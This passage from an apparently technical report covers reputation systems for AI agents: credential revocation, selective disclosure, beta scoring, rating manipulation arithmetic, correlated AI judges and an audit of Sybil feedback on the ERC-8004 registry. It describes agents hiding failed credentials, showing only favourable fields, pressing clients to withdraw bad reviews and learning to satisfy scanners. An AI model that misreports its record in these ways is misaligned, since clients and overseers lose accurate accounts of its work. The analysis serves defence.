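A credential can also become misleading after the client signs it, for instance when a missed flaw comes to light. Under the W3C's current standard for revocation, Bitstring Status List v1.0, each credential points to a position in a long row of zeros and ones that the issuer signs and publishes. The issuer changes the zero at that position to a one to revoke the credential permanently or to suspend it, which the issuer can later undo. The row has at least 131,072 positions and readers download all of it, so the issuer can't tell which credential a reader is checking.

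The client can withdraw its praise in this way without the agent's cooperation. But the agent will then stop showing the credential, and its list of 70 successes becomes a list of 69 with no sign of a failure. The client should therefore also publish the new finding. Revocation can also hide failures if an agent persuades an unhappy client to withdraw a bad credential. A public log should keep the original entry beside the withdrawal and the reason for it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no revocations of feedback, though it covers too early a period to show whether clients will revoke feedback.

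Expiry dates limit how long a test result counts, but the test date also matters. Kolb and Zhou model a sender who obtains evidence about a situation that changes over time. The sender discloses good news at once when the evidence is dated, but may otherwise hold it back and present it later as fresh. The issuer should therefore record when it tested the agent as well as when it signed the credential.

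Negative entries can also be wrong. A client might blame the agent for a flaw that the client's own programmers introduced after the audit. The fairest remedy is for the client to correct the entry and link the new version to the old one. If the client refuses, the agent should be able to attach a signed reply, perhaps with the fingerprint of the code it actually examined. ERC-8004 allows this by letting anyone append a response to a feedback entry. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that records state what they do not establish. The client's credential could then note that nobody had checked whether the flaw was present on the day of the audit.

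American credit reporting law gives consumers similar rights. A credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, and a consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file. Most unfavourable entries are removed after seven years. The law protects individuals, not software agents, but a registry could adopt the same rules. A right of reply also gives an agent some reason to show a bad credential instead of hiding it. But agents can write replies with little effort, so a reader should give weight only to those that come with evidence.

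### Completeness against privacy

Competitors could use a complete public record of the 100 audits to identify the agent's clients, and thieves could use it to find which clients had received a bad audit. Hiding the names helps only partly, since the remaining details can still identify a client. A permanent log also conflicts with European data protection law, which in some circumstances entitles people to have personal data deleted. An operator can reduce the conflict by logging only a hash of each entry combined with a random number, and storing the text and the number elsewhere. Once the operator deletes both, the hash reveals practically nothing about the entry.

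Selective disclosure lets an agent show only part of a credential. In one common method, the issuer combines each field with its own random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The agent later reveals the fields it chooses, with their random numbers, and the reader checks them against the signed list. An auditing agent could show the type of task and the outcome while concealing the client's name. It could also show that it audited a large bank while concealing that it found only two of the bank's eleven flaws. Some formats therefore let the issuer mark fields that the agent must always reveal, and the outcome should be one of them.

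A zero-knowledge proof goes further. It convinces a reader that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. Here the exact wording of the statement matters a great deal. Let S be the number of successful jobs and N the number of all jobs. To prove

S ≥ 50,

an agent needs only 50 different credentials that report success, and its failures make no difference. To prove

S/N ≥ 0.95,

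it also needs a value of N that the reader has reason to believe. If the agent can choose which credentials count towards N, it will pick its successes and prove a rate of 100%.

| True record | At least 50 successes | At least 95% of the credentials it picked | At least 95% of all jobs on a marketplace's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | Can prove | Can prove | Cannot prove |
| 50 of 5,000 | Can prove | Can prove | Cannot prove |
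| 48 of 50 | Cannot prove | Can prove | Can prove |

The agent in the last row has the best record, but it is the only one that cannot prove 50 successes. A client who asks for a minimum number of successes will therefore favour agents that have done a lot of work, even if they did most of it badly.

A marketplace could support the stronger proof by keeping a numbered list of each agent's jobs, arranging it in a tree, and signing the root together with the number of jobs, N. The agent then proves that it has read all N outcomes from that tree and that at least 95% of them are successes. The shop learns only that this statement is true. It has to trust the marketplace's list, which would not include jobs from other marketplaces.

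Chishti and colleagues list practical, privacy-preserving checks among the open problems. Even a perfect proof can leak information if an agent repeats it too often. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 19 of 20 jobs and proves on Monday that its success rate is at least 95%. If it finishes one more job on Tuesday and can no longer prove this, everyone knows that job failed, and the client may be easy to guess. Issuing proofs once a quarter, after many jobs, would make individual results much harder to infer.

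## Combining credentials into a score

Once the purchasing agent has as complete a record as it can get, it has to turn dozens of credentials into a score it can compare with other candidates' scores. The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well, but this gives 100% to an agent whose only job went well and 97% to an agent with 388 good audits out of 400, and few clients would prefer the beginner.

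### The beta method

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that takes the amount of evidence into account. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The score is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no record scores 0.5, one good job raises this to 0.67, and 388 good jobs out of 400 give 0.97.

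The method assumes that an agent has a fixed but unknown success rate, p. Before seeing any evidence, the reader treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r successes and s failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

p^r × (1 − p)^s.

This curve is a beta distribution, and the score m is its mean. Its standard deviation,

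√(m(1 − m) / (r + s + 3)),

shows how uncertain the reader should still be. Seven successes and one failure give a score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With ten times as many of each, the score is 0.87 and the standard deviation only 0.04.

An outcome can also be partly good. A client might count a thorough audit that arrived late as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure. *MiniRep* (2026) splits feedback this way in its baseline, which uses the beta method to weight AI agents that debate a question. The two parts should add up to 1 for each job, because Jøsang and Ismail's format otherwise lets a single rating carry any weight.

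The starting score of 0.5 means that nothing is known about an agent, but a reader may take it to mean that the agent fails half the time. An agent with two good jobs and five bad ones scores 0.33, so it could raise its score by whitewashing. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a system that lets agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. To show when evidence is lacking, Cairn reports a confidence value beside the score. With n ratings' worth of evidence, the confidence is n/(n + 3), so an unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero.

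No scoring formula can correct for credentials that an agent withholds. An agent that shows 70 good audits and hides 30 bad ones scores 0.99, but would score 0.70 on its full record.

### Discounts for age, value and issuer

Agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail give older ratings less weight. Each time a new rating arrives, they multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, an agent's whole history never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 jobs, so even an agent with a thousand perfect jobs can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

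Cairn instead discounts ratings by elapsed time, halving their weight every three days. This works well for a web service that thousands of agents call and that may break at any moment, but poorly for an auditor that does one job a week. Cairn pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low, so even if every job were perfect, the auditor's score would never get above about 0.56. Cairn's confidence in the score would peak at 0.29, so by default it would not recommend the auditor, because it requires a confidence of 0.3.

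Fading can also let bad agents get hired again. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, an agent that had been caught drew little work, its bad ratings faded, and other agents hired it again before the system caught it a second time. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, instead reduces the amount of evidence behind an idle agent's score without changing the score, so the agent keeps its 0.84 while the uncertainty around it grows. That seems fairer to an auditor between jobs. For the shop, though, a change of model is a better reason to discount old audits than a few months passing.

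Jobs also differ in value. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from larger transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial ones. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings because they had rated each other and made some honest sales first.

The last discount depends on who signed. Suppose the reader has had g good experiences with an issuer's statements and b bad ones. One favourable credential from that issuer then counts as

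2g / (2g + 3(b + 2))

of a success. A laboratory with 20 good statements and no bad ones gets a weight of 0.87. An issuer with three of each gets 0.29, and an unknown issuer gets zero. The zero protects the shop from invented clients, but it also silences honest first-time clients, and an auditor that works for small businesses may have few others.

In Jøsang and Ismail's design, a central rating service takes g and b from the issuer's own reputation as a trader, which is a weak guide to whether the issuer writes honest references. An excellent auditing agent may have good reason to write a bad reference for a competitor, so the shop should instead count how often the issuer's earlier statements proved correct.

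### Ten scans against thirty expert reviews

The hardest weight to choose is the one for how well the work was checked. Chishti and colleagues raise this problem with the two agents described earlier, α and β, which we call A and B here to avoid confusion with the beta distribution. A has 500 debugging jobs at 92% and 10 scanner-checked security audits, while B has 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 expert-reviewed audits at 85%. The paper doesn't give A's audit results, so we assume A passed all 10. We also round B's audit passes up to 26, since 85% of 30 is 25.5.

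| Evidence counted | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs, at full weight | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| Security audits only, at full weight | 0.917 | 0.844 |
| Security audits only, scans at 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| Security audits only, scans at 0.3 | 0.800 | 0.844 |

Keeping separate records for each kind of work does not put B ahead. B overtakes A only when the weight of a scan drops below 0.44. The ranking of checks that Chishti and colleagues propose allows both a weight of 0.3, which leads to hiring B, and a weight of 0.5, which leads to hiring A.

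The scores also don't show how close A and B are. At full weight, the two beta distributions imply an 80% chance that A's true success rate is higher than B's. Weighting scans at 0.3 lowers that chance to 48%, which is nearly even, but a buyer who saw only "0.844 against 0.800" might think that B had clearly won.

Somebody has to choose the weight each credential gets, and every candidate has a drawback. A marketplace earns a fee on every sale and may prefer cheap checks to count for a lot. A scanner company would give its own scans a high weight. The client has the best motive, since it suffers if the audit is bad, but a small shop has no data for working out a weight.

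Such data could exist. Suppose a scanner passes every good audit and a fraction f of bad ones. If agent A's true success rate is p, its chance of ten passes in a row is (p + f(1 − p))^10, and the reader can compute A's expected success rate directly without choosing a weight.

| Share of bad audits that the scanner passes | A's expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.74 |

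B comes out ahead once the scanner passes about half of the bad audits. Experts could estimate f by re-examining a random sample of the audits that the scanner had passed, and every client could use the result. They would have to repeat this because agents learn to satisfy a scanner. Chishti and colleagues list measuring strength as an open problem and suggest starting with how each check holds up under repeated use, especially when agents are optimising for it.

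### How one rating can move a mean

The beta method needs outcomes that count as good or bad. Many systems collect ratings on a scale and simply average them, as the built-in summary function of the ERC-8004 registry does. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the mean to any target t, as Xiong and colleagues show. Take an agent with 20 ratings that average 80. A single rating of 395 lifts the average to 95, and a single rating of −1,390 drops it to 10. A long record offers little protection if the registry accepts very large numbers. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

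Limiting each rating to a maximum V stops this attack but leaves a slower one. An attacker who adds k top ratings needs nm + kV to equal (n + k)t, which gives

k = n(t − m) / (V − t),

rounded up. To lift the same agent from 80 to 90 on a scale that ends at 100, the attacker must add 20 ratings of 100, as many as there were honest ones. Reaching 95 takes 60.

Lowering a good agent's score is much easier than raising it, because the score can fall further than it can rise. Three ratings of zero take the agent from 80 to just under 70. The shop should therefore be careful with sudden drops as well as sudden rises, particularly drops that a competitor could have caused.

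### Medians, trimmed means and caps

The median is the middle rating when all ratings are sorted. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. Xiong and colleagues recommend either one for registries, together with limits on the range of each rating and on how much each reviewer can contribute. The table shows how well each rule would protect an agent with 100 honest ratings.

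| Rule | What an attacker needs | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without limits | One extreme rating | Nothing |
| Mean with a limited range | A number that grows with the honest record | Real values outside the range |
| Mean after trimming 10% at each end | 12 extreme ratings before one enters the average | The worst tenth of the honest ratings |
| Median | About 100 ratings for full control | Everything except the middle |
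| One vote per issuer | A new identity for each vote | The extra knowledge of repeat clients |

Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, compared ways of combining ratings using hotel reviews from a travel site. They took the 100 most-reviewed hotels in each of four cities and added five-star ratings to a hotel until its rank changed. This took about five ratings on average when hotels were ranked by the mean, and about 19 when they were ranked by the median. Switching from the mean to the median moved a hotel by about ten places, even with no ratings added.

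The most fragile rule in their comparison was a mean that gave extra weight to recent reviews. Two fake ratings were enough to change a rank. A forgetting factor has the same weakness, because the weighting that makes a score respond quickly to real changes makes it respond just as quickly to fake ones. If an agent has succeeded in 800 of 1,000 jobs, ten fake successes raise its plain success rate from 80% to 80.2%. With λ = 0.9, they raise the discounted rate from 80% to about 93%.

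The median also gives raters less reason to exaggerate. Suppose five ratings average 4 and a sixth client thinks 3 would be right. A rating of 3 would bring the mean to 3.83, but a rating of 1 would bring it to 3.5, which is closer to what the client wants. Exaggerating this way doesn't help with a median, because only the order of the ratings matters. Garcin and colleagues suspect that much of the bias on review sites comes from clients who exaggerate to move the mean.

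But the median discards much of what the shop needs to know. If outcomes are only good or bad, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has the same median as one that succeeds 97% of the time. The median also hides rare disasters, as does a trimmed mean. An auditor with 18 ratings of 90 and two of zero, both from clients whose source code it leaked, has a mean of 81, but its median and 10% trimmed mean are both 90. A robust rule can't distinguish a lie from an honest report of something unusual, and for work on payment code the unusual report may be the most important one in the record. The shop should use a robust average for ordinary quality and read every report of theft or leaked data separately.

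Robust scores can also weaken an agent's incentive to behave well. For example, an agent with 100 perfect ratings could do 99 bad jobs without lowering its median rating. Garcin and colleagues concede that a score that changes easily may be better for encouraging good work.

Counting each issuer once limits the influence of a client who posts repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had posted 1,181 entries about the same agent. But the rule also gives a bank that has hired the agent 50 times no more weight than a one-time customer, even though the bank knows the agent far better. A cap of, say, five jobs per issuer would count some of the bank's extra experience, but an attacker can get around any cap by creating more issuers.

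None of these rules works once false ratings outnumber honest ones. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the score stayed accurate while dishonest raters were a clear minority, but abruptly became inaccurate as they approached half. Near that point, the beta method did no better than a median would have, since neither provides a way to tell which half of the raters is dishonest.

### When ten issuers are worth two

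Even honest issuers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Jøsang and Ismail's formula assumes that ratings are independent and adds them up. If ten companies sign credentials for an agent after reading the same laboratory report, they will all repeat any mistake in it, but the formula will count their credentials as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose n issuers each estimate an agent's quality, every estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two issuers have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The same number of independent issuers would have achieved v/n, so the group is worth only

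n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent issuers. Ten statements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. A thousand of them are still worth less than two, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived general limits of this kind.

Correlation between issuers' errors is a reason to discount their credentials, but agreement between their verdicts alone is not. Two careful laboratories will usually agree because both are right.

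AI reviewers make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Giving more weight to the better models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on any dataset in the study, because weighting can't add information that the panel lacks.

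Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Reviews bought from three AI companies therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to. In the same study, adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The three leading models were still more accurate than this larger panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so a client should not give up too much accuracy to gain independence.

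How a reader should combine statements depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) distinguishes observers who saw separate evidence, whose counts a reader should add, from observers who interpreted the same evidence, whose counts a reader should average. Suppose ten issuers all cite the test in which the candidate found 31 of 40 planted flaws. Adding their counts gives 310 of 400, which barely changes the score but shrinks its standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.021, so the reader would feel three times as sure without any new evidence.

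When credentials arrive one at a time, a reader might average the first two and then average the result with the third, which gives the third half the total weight. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) provides formulas that combine all sources at once. A simpler remedy is to include a test run identifier in each credential, so that the reader can count each run once.

Subtler links, such as reviewers having trained at the same firm, have no such identifier. Suppose one company reviewed all 30 of B's audits, and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 as a result. The 30 reviews then count as only 7.7 independent ones, and B's score falls from 0.84 to 0.79, just below the 0.80 that A gets with scans weighted at 0.3. If A's ten scans have the same correlation, A falls to 0.72 and B leads again. A reader who corrects for dependence in one record but not the other can easily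 pick the wrong agent.

### ATEP: trust by number of sessions

Some proposals avoid these choices by grading agents with a few simple thresholds. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026) specifies an "Agent Trust and Execution Passport" that a marketplace computes from its logs, signs, and lets an agent take elsewhere. The September 2026 version is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. ATEP's default rules have four tiers.

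| Tier | Sessions required | Other requirement | What the agent may newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0 | None | Read web pages |
| Basic | 10 | None | Click and type |
| Verified | 50 | A cryptographic key | Log in to accounts |
| Trusted | 200 | Approval by a person at the marketplace | Make payments |

The success rate does not affect the tier. The session count includes failures, so an agent that has failed all of its first 50 sessions qualifies as Verified if it has a key. An administrator may lower a tier by hand, but tiers never fall automatically. Stone says this is to prevent agents from manipulating the system by deleting sessions, although the draft already forbids deletion.

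The passport's append-only logs stop an agent from removing failures, which is why the draft calls the passport resistant to inflation. But an agent can still inflate its record by running many cheap sessions. In the sample passport, a session costs 38 cents on average, so an agent could reach 50 sessions for about $19. A session counts as "successful" if it finished, even if the result was bad.

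Other parts of the passport are more useful than the tier. The passport gives the numbers of successful and failed sessions, and the sample agent's 119 successes in 127 sessions correspond to a beta score of 0.93. It can also include badges that, unlike the tier, depend on results. One such badge requires a success rate of at least 95% over 50 or more sessions, and the marketplace reviews it every 90 days. *Deliberative Curation* bases its tiers on both an agent's score and its number of interactions, and ATEP could easily do the same.

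ATEP also allows a service to merge passports from several marketplaces by adding up the sessions and averaging the success rates, weighted by number of sessions. An agent with 5,000 page downloads at 99% and 40 security audits at 50% would show a merged success rate of 98.6%. The merged passport still lists each marketplace's figures separately. Stone recommends that marketplaces treat imported figures as advisory, and suggests that they may ask for a few local sessions before accepting an imported tier.

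### One score for everyone, or a rule for each reader

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) distinguishes systems that give each party one global score from those in which each participant has its own view of everyone else. Some systems of the second kind compute that view from a network of who trusts whom. A reader can also form its own view more simply by applying its own weights to published evidence.

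A universal score is quick to read, a newcomer to the market can use it on the first day, and two clients can discuss an agent without first comparing formulas. Agents benefit too. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* argues for a single score across blockchains because an agent's strong record on Ethereum doesn't count when a new client meets the agent on the Base network. It counts about 194,000 feedback entries that don't carry over from the chain where clients posted them.

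A universal score imposes one set of choices on clients who reasonably differ. A client with a harmless debugging job could reasonably count A's scans at full weight, while the shop, which has card numbers to protect, could reasonably count them at 0.3. Jøsang and Ismail say that no objective reputation exists, and define reputation as always belonging to an agent in the eyes of somebody. A published universal rule also gives every agent the same target, and under ATEP's rule the easiest way to raise a score is to run more sessions. *AgentValve* adds that an agent that sets payments directly from a global score has no built-in limit on its losses.

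ERC-8004 lets readers choose how to combine feedback into a score. Its registry stores no official score, and its summary function averages only the feedback that matches the reviewers and tags the caller selects. De Rossi and colleagues expected many independent services to offer more sophisticated scores. The shop could compare several of these if each service published its rule. Otherwise, it would have to trust a score without knowing how it was calculated, as with a website's 4.8 rating.

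If clients use different rules, low-scoring agents may also keep getting work and ratings. When simulated agents in Chard and colleagues' study chose partners at random or in proportion to their scores, Cairn detected nearly all of the liars. When every agent refused to deal with anyone who scored below 0.5, detection failed almost completely, because the liars got no more work and so no more bad ratings. Real clients won't hire suspected cheats just to collect data, but clients with little at stake may accept agents that the shop would reject. Their reports would show whether the shop was right.

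Local scoring is harder for the client. The computation is trivial, but a small shop is unlikely to have good estimates of λ or of a scanner's error rate, and will probably copy somebody else's defaults. If most clients copy the same defaults, the market has a universal score again, though any client can still change it for its own use. Publishing the evidence can also reveal who an agent's past clients were. An agent that many clients reject under private rules can't find out why or correct a mistake, so clients should tell rejected agents which entries counted against them.

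Cairn combines the two approaches by offering a ready-made score and publishing the ratings behind it, with the reviewers' reasons. Its scores are reproducible in the sense defined at the start, because replaying its log produces exactly the same scores. Developers can also run a new rule over the log to see which agents would rise or fall. However, every honest recomputation will include any false ratings in the log.

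Readers also have to find the bad reports. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search the reviews for suitable tools. In a test on 218 tools and data sources, the search placed the right one in the top five 65% of the time. The rate was 34% for those with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest. Reports of failure resembled the task description less than reports of success did. A purchasing agent that finds candidates through such a search should therefore look up each finalist by name and read its worst ratings before hiring it.

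## Auditing a live system: feedback on agents registered under ERC-8004

The records scored so far were mostly invented. ERC-8004, the registry standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, makes it possible to test on real records, because anyone can download every feedback entry and see which account wrote it. It differs somewhat from the system that the credential proposals describe, because almost anyone can write to the registry, whereas a relying party can accept credentials only from issuers it has chosen.

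### Three registries

De Rossi and colleagues published the first draft in August 2025, and registration on Ethereum opened on 29 January 2026. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, the first 10,000 agents registered within eight hours. The standard has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and can link it to a registration file, which lists the agent's services and how to reach them.
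- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks. An agent's owner names a validator and submits a fingerprint of the work. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean "failed" and 100 "passed".

According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a feedback entry contains the agent's number, the client's address, a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags. It can also name the service that the client used and link to a longer report, with the report's hash. To record 99.77% uptime, for example, a client writes 9977 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime". The registry takes the client's address from the transaction, so nobody can post under another account's address without its private key, and in this respect an entry is as authentic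 as a signed credential.

Anyone with an Ethereum account may post feedback on an agent, except the agent's owner and operators the owner has approved. Early drafts also required the agent to authorise a client before that client could leave feedback, but the deployed version does not. That requirement would have kept out competitors with invented complaints, but an agent could have refused to authorise a client who seemed likely to complain, and it could still have authorised its own second account. The *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* dates its open range of values, which replaced the drafts' score out of 100, to January 2026.

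The standard does not cover payments or penalties for dishonest validators, and it sets no official way to turn feedback into a score. De Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't guarantee that an agent can do what its registration file advertises.

### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback entries.

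| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting an entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

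Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but more than half of all registrations used the same stock description of a trading agent. According to the paper's abstract, 3% to 15% of agents had a "live" service, but this count is based on what the files declare, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. Only 0.9% of agents were in the best category of a finer classification, which also took into account signs that owners had maintained their agents after setup.

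The shop would have few agents to choose from. Among agents with a usable description, 1.4% on Base and 0.2% on Ethereum advertised work in security or risk, or about 300 agents on Base and 16 on Ethereum. These figures reflect only what the agents claim they can do.

### Dollars, points and yes-or-no answers

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a client can rely on it. One is that the entries in the average measure the same thing on the same scale. To test this, they compared the values clients had posted under each tag.

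On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues, typically one to two thousand dollars. Another 2,946 Base entries, tagged "trade", all had the value 0, apparently meaning "no". An unfiltered average treats each of these zeros as the worst possible rating. Even an endorsement can lower an agent's average. For example, if an agent has three ratings of 90 out of 100 and receives one endorsement under the tag "miner-vouch", where 1 means "yes", its average drops from 90 to 68.

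The standard's remedy is to average only entries with the same tag, but this doesn't always help. The 19 entries tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests that some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100. Clients also used the "reachable" tag for both yes-or-no answers and ratings. Honest clients cause the same problem when they choose different scales.

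An appendix compares the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain. For the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, the scores should have shown some correlation if both mostly reflected the agent's quality.

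### The price of a score above 90

The second condition is that a few dishonest entries can't move the score very far. As the previous section explained, a single extreme value can move a plain average to any target, so Xiong and colleagues also asked what would happen if the registry capped every value at 100. They used only tags that had at least ten entries and whose values seemed to run from 0 to 100.

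The median agent on each blockchain needed one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer, and the share was above 60% for a target of 95. This is largely because the records were short. Rated agents averaged 2.0 entries on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. If values were capped, the average of an agent with hundreds of ratings would be harder to change, but few agents had that many.

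The third condition is that manipulation should cost more than it can bring in. Posting feedback requires only a transaction fee, and the researchers read the fees from the blockchain's receipts. Since the median agent needs one entry, the median cost of moving an agent past 90 is one fee, which ranges from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

To estimate what an attacker might gain, they added up the payments that agents on Base had received through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for services in digital dollars. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. These figures exclude payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments through a marketplace's escrow, so many agents will have earned more.

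The comparison is loose, because the $0.70 is money an agent has already earned, and an attacker who changes the agent's rating does not receive it. The next client cares about how much it could lose by trusting the wrong agent, which for the shop could include every card number that passes through its checkout. On the other hand, most of these agents had received so little money that few people had much reason to attack them. The low cost of an attack is well established, but the audit gives only a rough idea of the reward.

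### Did the client ever use the agent?

The last condition is groundedness, meaning that each entry reflects a real interaction. Xiong and colleagues checked the file attached to each entry for proof of payment or a task identifier. They found proof of payment in 770 entries on Base, two on Ethereum and none on BNB Smart Chain. Task identifiers were also rare, appearing in 43 entries on Base and 38 on Ethereum.

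Because clients might have paid without saying so, the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone a digital-dollar payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the entries. A reviewer who had paid only a different agent would pass this test, while a client who used a free service, paid in another currency or paid from a second account would fail it. The test shows that most entries have no payment of this kind behind them, but not that the reviewers never used the agents.

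Stronger evidence comes from an appendix that sorts the rated agents by the state of their registration files. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no file when the study ended. A client could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or where to reach them. Some may have found clients through other channels, but it is unlikely that most of these ratings describe work that somebody ordered and received.

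Clients could cite plenty of real transactions in their feedback. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents each, and 418,959 feedback entries on Base since the registry opened. Even if every entry had followed a separate payment in that month, fewer than 4% of the payments would have led to feedback. However, many of the sellers may not be registered agents.

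### Reviewers with the same first funder

Xiong and colleagues then looked for Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party controls and presents as independent. The registry blocks an owner's own account from rating the owner's agent, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. The new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and the money leaves a trail. The researchers followed it in three steps:

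1. For each reviewer, they found the account that first sent it any currency.
2. They traced that account to its own first funder, and so on back to a root.
3. They grouped reviewers with the same root, merging groups across blockchains where the same addresses appeared on both.

They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) because many people use the same contract. The table shows what they found and what happened to agents' scores when they removed the flagged entries.

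| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback entries flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for agents with some feedback left | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, the pattern looks like promotion. Flagged reviewers had raised scores, and they had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a client would be most likely to consider. On BNB Smart Chain, removing the flagged entries raised scores, so those entries had not made agents look better, at least where other feedback existed for comparison. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated almost every rated agent, including 98.5% of those with no file.

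### Could an exchange explain the pattern?

An exchange could easily produce many of these links. When a person buys currency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new account, the first funds come from one of the exchange's wallets, which also funds thousands of strangers' accounts. Such wallets are usually ordinary accounts, so ignoring smart contracts does not exclude them, and the paper describes no other step that would. The risk seems highest on Base, since the exchange Coinbase built that network. Tracing funds back through several accounts increases the risk, because two reviewers who got their first coins from different friends will share a root if both friends used the same exchange.

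A platform that gives new users a little currency for fees would leave the same trail. The audit documents platforms that registered agents in bulk and passed them on to others, and such a platform could also set up accounts for reviewers.

Two figures from the appendices allow a partial test. On Base, 669 entries cite a payment authorisation number, and each number can be traced to a real payment. All but one of these payments went to the escrow contract of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Yet the funder rule flagged 713 of the 770 Base entries with any payment proof, leaving 57 unflagged, so it flagged at least 612 of the 669 entries that cite a real payment.

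This could have happened in several ways. Operators may have hired their own agents through the marketplace. Reviewers may have copied the transaction numbers of other people's payments, which are public and which the registry does not check. Or the marketplace may have funded its customers' accounts, in which case the rule mistook genuine clients for a single party. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment does not indicate that an entry is genuine, but the same figures would result if the rule were wrongly flagging paying customers. Checking whether the account that made each payment belongs to the reviewer who cited it could narrow down the explanations.

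In some cases the reviewers' behaviour settles the question. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. Afterwards, 79 of the accounts never made another transaction, which is hard to explain innocently. The funder rule would have ignored this funding because it passed through a smart contract. The researchers found the group by tracing who operated the contract.

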